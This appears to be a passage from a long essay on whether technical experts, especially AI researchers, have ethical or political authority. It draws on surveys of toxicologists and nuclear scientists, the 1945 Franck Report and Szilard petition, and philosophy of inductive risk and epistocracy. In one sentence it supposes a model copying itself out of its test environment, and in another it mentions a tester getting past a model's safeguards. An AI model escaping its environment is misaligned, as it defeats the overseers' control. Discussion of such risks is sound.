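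The largest update is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), which used lists of words to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Computer vision papers still emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but only two of the ten concern ethics or society, so the seven may not include either of them.

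The two teams disagree about method. Birhane and colleagues found that automatic searches missed values that were expressed subtly. Jiang and colleagues could cover over 2,000 times as many papers, but they warn against judging the values expressed in a full paper from its abstract, which has even less room for doubts.

### AI safety as a culture of its own

The studies above mostly criticise mainstream engineering, often from the viewpoint of AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. AI safety, which has concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control, has its own habits and rewards. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI safety grew out of communities interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It examines the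 field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

They illustrate the culture with an imaginary student who worries about AI, joins a reading group, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers she finds on the same forums. By then the community has shaped what she studies, where she works and whose research she trusts.

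The four stages that could hide the harm to tenants instead draw attention to loss of control. Reading groups teach it as a serious technical problem, forecasters quantify it, prizes and grants reward work on it, and career advisers tell people they could do that work for a living. As a result, a risk that most machine-learning papers never mentioned gained a community that thinks about it constantly. That community may give less attention to risks that its reading lists leave out.

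Funding could narrow the field's interests further. Ahmed and colleagues point to the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed in 2022 through a fund that collapsed with his company. The sources of funding have since become more varied. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

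The same analysis found that money and scientific attention seldom go to the same research topics. Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, attracted about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This counts against the idea that donors simply choose what the field studies. But AI companies also employ interpretability researchers, whose salaries don't appear as grants, so employers may have more influence than donors.

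People in the field have several replies to the charge that their fears are a product of their social circle. One is that the fear of losing control is much older than their community. Even *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. Another is that people outside the community share the fear, as Grace's survey showed, though some of the researchers who answered may have picked it up from the community's publicity.

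Another reply is that independence was useful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which let them avoid academia's "baggage" but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. If conference reviewers mainly rewarded performance and novelty, people who wanted to study a danger that did not yet exist had good reason to go elsewhere. But they also gave up regular criticism from reviewers who didn't share their assumptions.

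Members disagree about how well this has worked. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), another LessWrong post, says the founders did "a pretty good job overall" and notes that the number of people in the field has grown exponentially. This growth shows that the community recruits well, but it doesn't show that the community's forecasts are right.

Critics in AI ethics say that safety researchers are trained to reason about imaginary future systems and so neglect people whom real systems are already harming. Safety researchers reply that people trained to demand documented victims can't prepare for an unprecedented disaster. Both complaints could be true. Almost none of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read discussed harm of any kind, which offers little reassurance to either side.

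The division between the camps also depends on how people define safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for including any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would bring work on bias and privacy into the field. At present, researchers collaborate much more within their own camp than with the other. A shared definition might lead more of them to read each other's work, but it would not settle which harms should get funding first.

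One way to test their accusations would be to give both camps descriptions of the same 20 AI systems before release, ask each camp to list the likely harms, and check the lists two years later. This would show which present-day harms each camp tends to miss, but it would help much less in judging who is right about extinction.

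## Evidence from physicists, toxicologists and nuclear engineers

It may take years to learn which of AI researchers' fears were justified, but toxicologists, nuclear engineers and weapons physicists have longer records of working on dangerous things for companies, governments and universities. Some studies of these professions compare people who had similar training but different employers, which helps separate the effect of technical knowledge from the effect of the employer. Enough time has also passed to check some of the physicists' political forecasts.

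### Similar training, different employers

In 1978 the US government held two months of hearings on how to decide which workplace chemicals cause cancer. The responses led Frances Lynn to suspect that scientists' technical assumptions were related to their politics and their employers. *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986) tested this through interviews with 136 specialists in workplace hazards, all occupational physicians or industrial hygienists. Lynn chose them at random from professional lists in three parts of the United States, and in most categories 75% to 85% replied to the first request.

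Among government scientists, 69% agreed that a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in laboratory animals should be treated as a cancer risk to people, compared with 52% of university scientists and 27% of industry scientists. When asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, 80% of industry scientists said yes, compared with 37% of government scientists. Most academics agreed with the industry scientists. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that there was no conclusive biological evidence either way, so people had to rely on something besides the biological evidence to answer.

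Politics was one possible explanation. Among those who told Lynn how they had voted in 1980, 31 of the 49 who believed in thresholds had chosen Ronald Reagan, compared with eight of the 26 who did not. But 89% of the industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose as a result. They disagreed with government scientists mainly about how much evidence it takes to call something a risk.

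Toxicologists show a similar pattern. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology (*Intuitive Toxicology*, first published in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus). Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The table shows how many agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

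| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 1993 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 1994 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and universities is 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Given the size of the groups, either the Canadian or the British gap could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to produce a gap in the same direction in all three countries.

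In the British survey, 52% of industry toxicologists and 37% of academics agreed with a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the statement specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell to 30% in industry but barely changed among academics. Industry toxicologists apparently trusted animal tests less when the results could cost their companies money.

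A more charitable explanation is that someone could reasonably trust animal tests in general but distrust cancer studies, which often give animals enormous doses. Of all the British toxicologists, 85.5% thought that effects seen only at high doses led such studies to overestimate the risk to people. Industry toxicologists also did more testing than academics, so they may have been more aware of its limits. But academics knew about the doses too, and it is suspicious that the people who gave the objection most weight worked for companies that make chemicals.

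These questions leave a lot of room for judgement. In the British and Canadian surveys, toxicologists read a table of results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and rated the evidence that it caused cancer. Only eight people in each country gave the same four ratings as most of the official American expert panel. Slovic (1999) argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists' views of risk as they do the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Forecasting what future AI systems will do probably goes further beyond those limits than interpreting a two-year mouse study.

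### Whether selection explains the employer gap

The gap Lynn found remained after she controlled for age, sex, region, religion and fathers' education, which rules out some simple kinds of selection. Selection by politics is still possible, since conservatives may both prefer to work in industry and tend to believe in thresholds. Comparing Reagan voters in industry with those in government would help, but a sample of 136 is too small to split that finely with much confidence.

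The balance of men and women can explain only a small part of the 10-point gap between academic and industry toxicologists. Female toxicologists in Britain rated 27 of 29 hazards as riskier than their male colleagues did, and women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of those in industry. But even if women had been 20 points more likely than men to think that animal cancers predict human ones, their larger share among academics would account for about three of the 10 points.

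Their jobs also differed, with academics doing more research and industry toxicologists more product testing. Slovic and colleagues conclude from the Canadian data that the employer effects are real but that separating their causes would take further research. None of these surveys questioned people before they took their jobs, so they share the main weakness of the surveys comparing AI experts at universities and companies. But gaps also appear within toxicology, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap among AI experts to academics from ethics and social science.

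### Physicists, biologists and nuclear waste

Experts' views of risk also vary by field, separately from who employs them. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) analysed the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories.

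These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large. If 1,011 people were split into two roughly equal groups, a gap of about six percentage points would be significant by the usual test.

The difference between fields makes it harder to leave a question to "the experts". Physicists know more about how a waste container might fail and biologists know more about what the leak would do to living cells, so both have relevant technical knowledge, yet they reach different conclusions. Some of the difference may predate their training. In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found that male scientists saw substantially less nuclear risk than female scientists, and that different levels of scientific training did not explain the gap.

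*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, also measured trust, apparently using the same survey. The team wrote to members of a scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large nuclear facilities. About two-thirds replied, a very high rate compared with AI surveys. The team also telephoned 1,098 members of the public. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, paid for the work.

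Only 28% of the scientists thought that transporting nuclear waste carried "a lot" of risk or "extreme" risk, compared with 65% of the public. Yet the scientists trusted the department in charge no more than the public did. The table shows how much each group would trust statements about a controversial decision on nuclear and chemical waste, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Who made the statement | Scientists' trust | Public's trust |
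|---|---|---|
| University research scientists | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Scientists at US national laboratories | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Environmental Protection Agency spokespersons | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| National environmental groups' spokespersons | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Department of Energy spokespersons | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear power plants' spokespersons | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Chemical companies' spokespersons | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Scientists rated their colleagues in the national laboratories highly and the department that owned the laboratories poorly. Wording probably explains part of this gap, because the survey asked about "scientists" at the laboratories but "spokespersons" for the department, and people tend not to trust spokespersons. Still, although the scientists saw much less danger than the public did, they trusted the department slightly less. An AI researcher who thinks the technology is fairly safe may likewise have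 a low opinion of the company selling it.

### Closeness to the work

Scientists can also differ in how closely they work with the technology they are judging. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this difference in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his book on the engineers who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. These systems estimate a missile's position from its measured acceleration, without any outside signal. The United States never flew a missile along its wartime route, over the North Pole to the Soviet Union, so engineers had to infer its wartime accuracy from tests elsewhere, mostly over the Pacific.

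MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and the ignorant to be afraid. Missile guidance engineers knew which assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures and could be candid about their doubts. The officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but hadn't produced the figures were the most certain of the figures. Outsiders, including opponents of nuclear weapons and people who preferred bombers, had the most doubts.

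MacKenzie draws this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty starts fairly high among the makers, falls to its lowest point, the "certainty trough", among committed users, and rises again among outsiders. The curve is a sketch that summarises several pieces of research, so it can't be used to predict how much surer a user will be than a maker. In AI, the committed user might be an executive who has staked a company's future on a model that somebody else trained.

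O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's work and conclude that their survey of AI researchers supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that those closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. This doesn't follow from their data, because nearly all their respondents worked closely with AI. Three-quarters said that their jobs mostly involved it, and another 20% said "somewhat". They could still have compared those two groups, of roughly 3,200 and 850 people, but the comparisons they report are by characteristics such as gender, type of employer and belief in AGI.

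Even that comparison would have been a poor test, because a biologist who spends all day using a ready-made model could truthfully say that the job mostly involves AI, yet would count as a user in MacKenzie's scheme. The survey's comparisons with the British public don't support the claim either. The public is further from AI research, but it was much less hopeful about AI than the researchers were and seemed less certain. When asked what data companies should be free to train on, 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers.

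The survey shows that AI researchers hold a wide range of opinions, but not that individual researchers are unsure. If 50 people are certain that AGI is coming and 50 are certain that it isn't, they disagree completely, but none of them is uncertain. A proper test of the certainty trough in AI would ask the same questions, with room to express doubt, of people who train frontier models, people who build products on them, executives who buy those products, and people who do none of these things.

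### The atomic scientists of 1945

The physicists who built the atomic bomb worked about as closely with a technology as anyone can, and they left a detailed record of their political advice. Many had joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not get it first. Almost everyone else stayed. By May 1945, Germany had surrendered and the likely target was Japan.

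At the project's laboratory in Chicago, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a report to the government, dated 11 June. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. It wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, to representatives of the Allied nations.

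Five days later, a Scientific Panel of four physicists (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) gave the opposite advice. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" raised by atomic power.

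The four physicists disclaimed political expertise in the same document in which they made a political judgement. They could assess whether a demonstration bomb might fail to explode, but whether a successful one would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender depended on Japanese politics, which none of them had studied. Franck's committee had also said that it did not claim authority on national policy before it recommended a policy.

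On 12 July, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists.

| Preferred course | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 |
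| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but don't use it militarily | 16 |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 3 |

It is hard to know what the 69 who chose a "military demonstration in Japan" wanted, because the phrase could mean destroying an isolated naval base or a city. Compton, who had already backed direct military use, told the army that this option matched his own preference. The same poll can be summarised as 85% rejecting simply using the bomb to greatest military effect, or as 61% favouring some kind of military use in Japan. Today's surveys of AI researchers have the same problem.

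Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, was already circulating a petition to President Truman when Daniels took the poll. The first version was dated 3 July, and the final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms, and even then to consider his moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels, as the rules required. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August, and Truman does not seem to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

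The Franck Report's political forecasts have a mixed record. It predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949. Groves had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years. The three-to-four-year estimate was the committee's best forecast and its most technical one, because it depended on how hard the physics and engineering would be for a capable rival. It was accurate partly because Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet effort.

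The committee was less successful at predicting public opinion. It doubted that Americans would approve of their country using such a weapon first if they understood its effects, but in a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved of the bombings. Few of them can have known much about radiation sickness at the time, so the committee could have claimed that the public didn't yet understand the effects. Nobody can test the committee's central political claim, that a demonstration would have made international control more likely. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so it is doubtful that a demonstration would have won his trust.

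The scientists had no visible influence on the decision to bomb Japan. On 21 June, the officials advising the Secretary of War reaffirmed their recommendation to use the bomb without warning. Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. Their lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. International control, which many of them thought mattered more, failed. They seem to have been most effective on a question that Congress could settle without Soviet agreement.

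### How weapons scientists came to trust their laboratory

The 1945 documents record what scientists advised, but they contain little about how people live with such work for decades. In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved to Livermore, California, to study the staff of its nuclear weapons laboratory. He couldn't enter the classified areas, so he interviewed scientists, lived among them and took part in town life. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

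Gusterson found that many of the weapons scientists were liberals, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. He had expected more conservatives, or more people in denial. The scientists had thought about the ethics of their work, and most said they built weapons so that nobody would use them. Many had also chosen Livermore for ordinary reasons, such as interesting physics, good equipment and not having to compete for university grants.

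Staff came to trust the institution more through their work. New staff waited months for a security clearance, and then could no longer discuss their work with their families, which drew them closer to their colleagues. Designers gained standing by seeing a weapon through to an underground nuclear test. Gusterson interprets the tests as rituals as well as experiments. Each time a device behaved as its designers had predicted, they felt more strongly that people could control these weapons.

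A successful test is good evidence that a designer understands a device, but no evidence that a president will stay calm in a crisis or that a radar operator won't mistake a flock of geese for an attack. If Gusterson is right, scientists' confidence in the technology they could test supported their trust in political institutions they couldn't test. AI staff who watch a model repeatedly pass safety evaluations could make the same mistake about the company that will decide how to use it.

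Gusterson's account of socialisation is convincing in its details, but it describes a self-selected group. He met most of the scientists after they had joined, and people who found the work intolerable would rarely have applied.

### What is different about AI

Working at a frontier AI lab is more like being a toxicologist in industry than being a weapons physicist. Livermore's scientists worked for the University of California under a government contract, earning salaries, and did not get rich from new warheads. Many AI staff own part of the company whose risks they are judging. Neither Lynn's chemical company scientists nor Gusterson's weapons designers are known to have had a stake that large. If an ordinary salary can accompany a 27-point gap in how toxicologists interpret animal tests, shares worth millions might accompany a larger one, although nobody has measured this.

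Weapons physicists also worked under more secrecy than AI researchers. They could not publish their main results, and Szilard had to send his petition through the general who opposed it. AI developed as an open field, and its researchers can still warn the public on the day they resign. But the field is becoming less open as companies take over the leading research. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the companies' interest in secrecy could make researchers harder to reach and to hear.

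AI researchers face competitive pressure from more directions than nuclear physicists did. Franck's committee worried about rival governments, whereas a frontier lab faces rival firms as well. But those firms also give its staff other places to work. An American who wanted to design nuclear warheads in 1985 could work at Livermore or Los Alamos, and both served the same government. An AI researcher who loses faith in one lab can join another with different leaders and a different policy on military work, though those leaders will be under much the same pressure to keep up.

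## Arguments about whether technical experts have ethical or political authority

In 1945 the four physicists of the Scientific Panel said they had no special competence in politics while advising the government to use the atomic bomb. They were acting in two of three possible roles. A witness reports findings, an adviser recommends what to do, and a decision-maker makes the decision for other people. A safety tester at an AI company is a witness when she reports that she got past a model's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, an adviser when she recommends waiting three months, and a decision-maker only if she can stop the release. Some people argue for giving experts authority by showing that they deserve one of these roles, then assuming that they deserve another.

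### Seeing the danger first

The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 based their case partly on their closeness to the technology. The argument is that people who build a system often learn of its dangers before anyone else can, and anyone who learns of a serious danger ought to warn the people it threatens. On this view, builders ought to speak up and others ought to listen.

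This is a good argument for taking engineers' warnings seriously. It doesn't require engineers to be wise, because other people can check the warnings. But being the first to notice a danger doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how to respond to it.

A defender of experts can reply that an emergency may leave no time to warn anyone. If a model starts copying itself out of its test environment, the engineer who notices should cut the connection without waiting for the board to meet. This gives whoever notices first some power, but only to stop something, and only until someone with a better claim to decide can take over. There is time, however, to consult other people about whether anyone should build such models at all.

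Builders also don't see every danger first. The tenants whom a ranking tool turns away will probably notice its faults before its engineers do.

### Responsibility for what one makes

The Google signatories also wrote that their proximity to AI gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses. People who knowingly help to cause a harm have a stronger duty to prevent it than bystanders do. AI researchers knowingly help to build systems that may do harm, so they have a stronger duty to prevent that harm.

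Both premises are plausible, but a duty is different from a right to decide. A company that pollutes a river has a duty to clean it up, but the town should not let the company set the pollution limit. People who build a technology often have pay, shares and a reputation at stake, which is a reason for someone else to judge their work.

The best reply is that it is unfair to blame people for something they had no power to prevent. If society holds engineers responsible for a system, it should let them refuse to build it. That seems right, but a right to refuse covers only a person's own labour. That right becomes closer to a veto when very few people can do the work. If only 50 people in the world could train a certain model and all of them refused, they would have decided for everyone that it would not be trained.

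### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that ethical judgement is already part of technical work, so experts couldn't leave it to others even if they wanted to. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons as follows:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
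3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that their first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

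Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for three more months, and its testers estimate a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. Further testing would fix any danger. If D is the loss from delaying a safe model and L is the loss from releasing a dangerous one, delaying has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of danger is above D ÷ (D + L).

| Whose losses count | Delaying a safe model (D) | Releasing a dangerous model (L) | Delay if the chance of danger is above |
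|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 10% |
| Everyone's | $0.2 billion | $19.8 billion | 1% |

At 4%, an executive who counts only the company's losses will release the model and an official who counts everyone's losses will delay it, even though they agree about the test results.

One objection is that the testers should report the 4% and let somebody else weigh the consequences, which is roughly the view the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin took. Rudner answered that reporting 4% means accepting the hypothesis that the chance is 4%, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. His answer is clever but not very convincing, because a tester can give an estimate and say how rough it is without treating it as established. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument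 is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a stronger answer. She argues that scientists run inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim, long before they have a number to report. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. The study became central to the limits that regulators set. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different tumour counts. In 1990, the seven experts voted on how to classify the growths because they could not agree.

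A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, while treating them all as cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous. The first error harms public health and the second costs industry money. Reducing one makes the other more likely unless somebody pays for a better study, and a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally help, but the two higher doses left visible liver damage, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

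They also had to choose how to interpret the results. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe threshold dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not. With only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect one extra case of cancer per 100 rats, so the apparent threshold might have appeared only because the study was small.

Similarly, the AI testers might have reached 4% by grading borderline answers as harmless, or 12% by grading them as harmful. At 12%, even the executive who counts only the company's losses should delay. An executive who sees only the 4% figure can't know that the decision depended on how the testers graded borderline answers.

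Douglas limits her argument. Values matter little when error has almost no chance of occurring or would affect nobody outside the research. They also affect only how much evidence to demand, so wanting a model to be safe is not evidence that it is.

Rudner and Douglas show that experts make ethical judgements, but not that they make them well. Their arguments could even justify taking some of those judgements away from experts. For example, a legislature could set the 1% limit in advance, and testers could publish their results with the borderline answers graded both ways. But no legislature can foresee every borderline answer, so the testers would keep some discretion, and a technical witness is probably never perfectly neutral.

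### Judging outside one's own field

Grading a borderline answer is at least close to a tester's daily work, but experts have a weaker claim to authority on questions further from their own work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines experts who rely on their expertise in one field to pass judgement in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. One example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work.

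Many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack another field's relevant evidence or skills have reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. Good defences are rare, so most experts in this position should lower their confidence.

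He considers three defences. An expert might say that the other field has nothing to teach. This is fair to say of astrology, but people often dismiss fields they don't understand. An expert might claim to have conclusive evidence already, but would then have to explain why informed people still disagree. The most tempting defence is that skills carry over from one field to another.

Research on learning gives this last defence only limited support. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task closely resembled the old one. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats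 and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. Experts who enter a new field may apply a familiar method just as confidently, and they have no track record there to check their judgement against.

Ballantyne allows experts to investigate any question, provided they don't hold confident opinions about it too soon. They may also make conditional claims, such as "if you won't accept a 1% risk, you should wait", and work with people from the field they are entering, who can test their conclusions. An adviser who does all this can be useful on questions that no single field can answer.

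Critics have found gaps in the argument. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, which matters because members of a field could draw them to keep critics out. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that they also need a sense of how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking other people's opinions very seriously. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) holds that a good account should also cover trespassers who don't admit to trespassing. Ballantyne's principle applies only to people who recognise that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did.

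Ballantyne doesn't criticise Pauling's peace campaign, although it was at least as far from chemistry as vitamins were. One possible reason is that doctors are clearly the experts on cancer, but it is much less clear who is an expert on whether a country should have nuclear weapons.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Even someone with every relevant kind of expertise might have no right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the usual argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that such answers exist or that so few people know them. The philosopher David Estlund instead attacks the step from knowing to ruling. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this step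 the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund acknowledged in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question of what gives an expert authority can have a good answer. A doctor may know best about an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks the justification has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but some mistaken ones do. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can doubt someone's expertise even when it is real.

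Estlund argues that knowledge matters in politics, because if only fairness mattered, tossing a coin would be as good as holding an election and would cost much less. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth. Estlund's argument gives technical experts a role in politics like that of expert witnesses, who can testify but can't convict anyone.

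In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a better justification for power than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test seemed close to circular. The first objection works against simple majority rule, but Estlund claims that democracy is the most reliable procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss, because the result depends on which views Estlund disqualifies. Rule by experts would pass his test if doubting the experts were enough to disqualify someone.

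The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote, rather than that experts should have power. But the remaining voters would still rule everyone else, and somebody would have to write the test of competence. The test's subject would affect who could vote, since most legislators would fail a test on machine learning and most engineers would fail one on constitutional law.

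### Experts without certificates

Decision-makers still need to know which experts to listen to. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans point out that governments usually have to act before scientists agree. Collins and Evans wanted to recognise more kinds of expert without treating everyone as an expert.

Collins and Evans distinguish interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with specialists, from contributory expertise, which is enough to do the specialists' work. They count scientists as ordinary citizens outside their own specialism, so a physicist's opinion on farm soils would deserve no more weight than a shopkeeper's. They make some allowance for people who manage large scientific projects, because a manager who once did specialist work in a related field knows what such work involves, even without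 being able to do everyone's job.

Collins and Evans also separate the technical side of a decision, where people with relevant expertise contribute, from the political side, where everyone with a stake has rights. If Douglas is right, the two are hard to separate, because a pathologist who grades a slide is also weighing public health against the costs to industry. Collins and Evans accept that their boundaries are fuzzy but think people can still use them. That is reasonable as long as nobody shuts down a dispute about whose losses count by calling it technical.

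One of their main cases comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's 1992 study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and said the ban would last three weeks.

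The three-week forecast came from research on clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. Upland soils are acid and peaty, so the caesium kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about their sheep. They tested whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination by spreading it on plots of hillside and fencing sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

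The farmers knew more than the scientists about sheep and grazing, but Wynne doesn't suggest that they knew how caesium behaves in peat. Collins and Evans regard them as uncertified experts, whose knowledge the scientists should have added to their own. The farmers' success is therefore not an argument for giving every member of the public a say on technical questions, since most people lack such relevant experience.

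The two sides later learned to cooperate. Farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. They came to trust scientists from a local institute who were open about uncertainty, but they never came to trust the central government. In 2010, farmers, officials and radiation experts discussed a new risk assessment, which estimated that even the more exposed consumers would receive at most about a fifth of the usual reference level each year. The government lifted the remaining restrictions after a public consultation. By then the farmers served as witnesses and advisers, but they still didn't make the decision.

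### Who would be the expert instead

Moral philosophers might have a special claim to ethical judgement even if engineers don't. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that philosophers have an advantage over most people. He held that reaching a sound moral view takes relevant facts, valid reasoning, a grasp of moral concepts and time to think. Moral philosophers have practice in the reasoning and the concepts, and their job gives them the time.

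David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that philosophers ultimately base their moral theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand and use, so it would be odd for philosophers to claim authority over the people whose judgements support their theories. His argument did not rest on philosophers' disagreements with each other.

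A defender of Singer could point to linguists, who depend on ordinary speakers for evidence but can still explain rules those speakers follow without noticing. Philosophers may likewise be better at working out what a moral principle implies, and Archard allows that they may have a limited expertise of this kind. He adds that respect for autonomy and democracy gives philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them. Singer's claim is also partly factual, and experiments on ethicists have tested whether their training helps.

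If moral skill comes from facts, reasoning and time, as Singer argues, an AI researcher who has spent years studying the ethics of their work may have a good deal of it. But the skill would come from that study, and a colleague who trains models equally well but hasn't studied ethics might have none.

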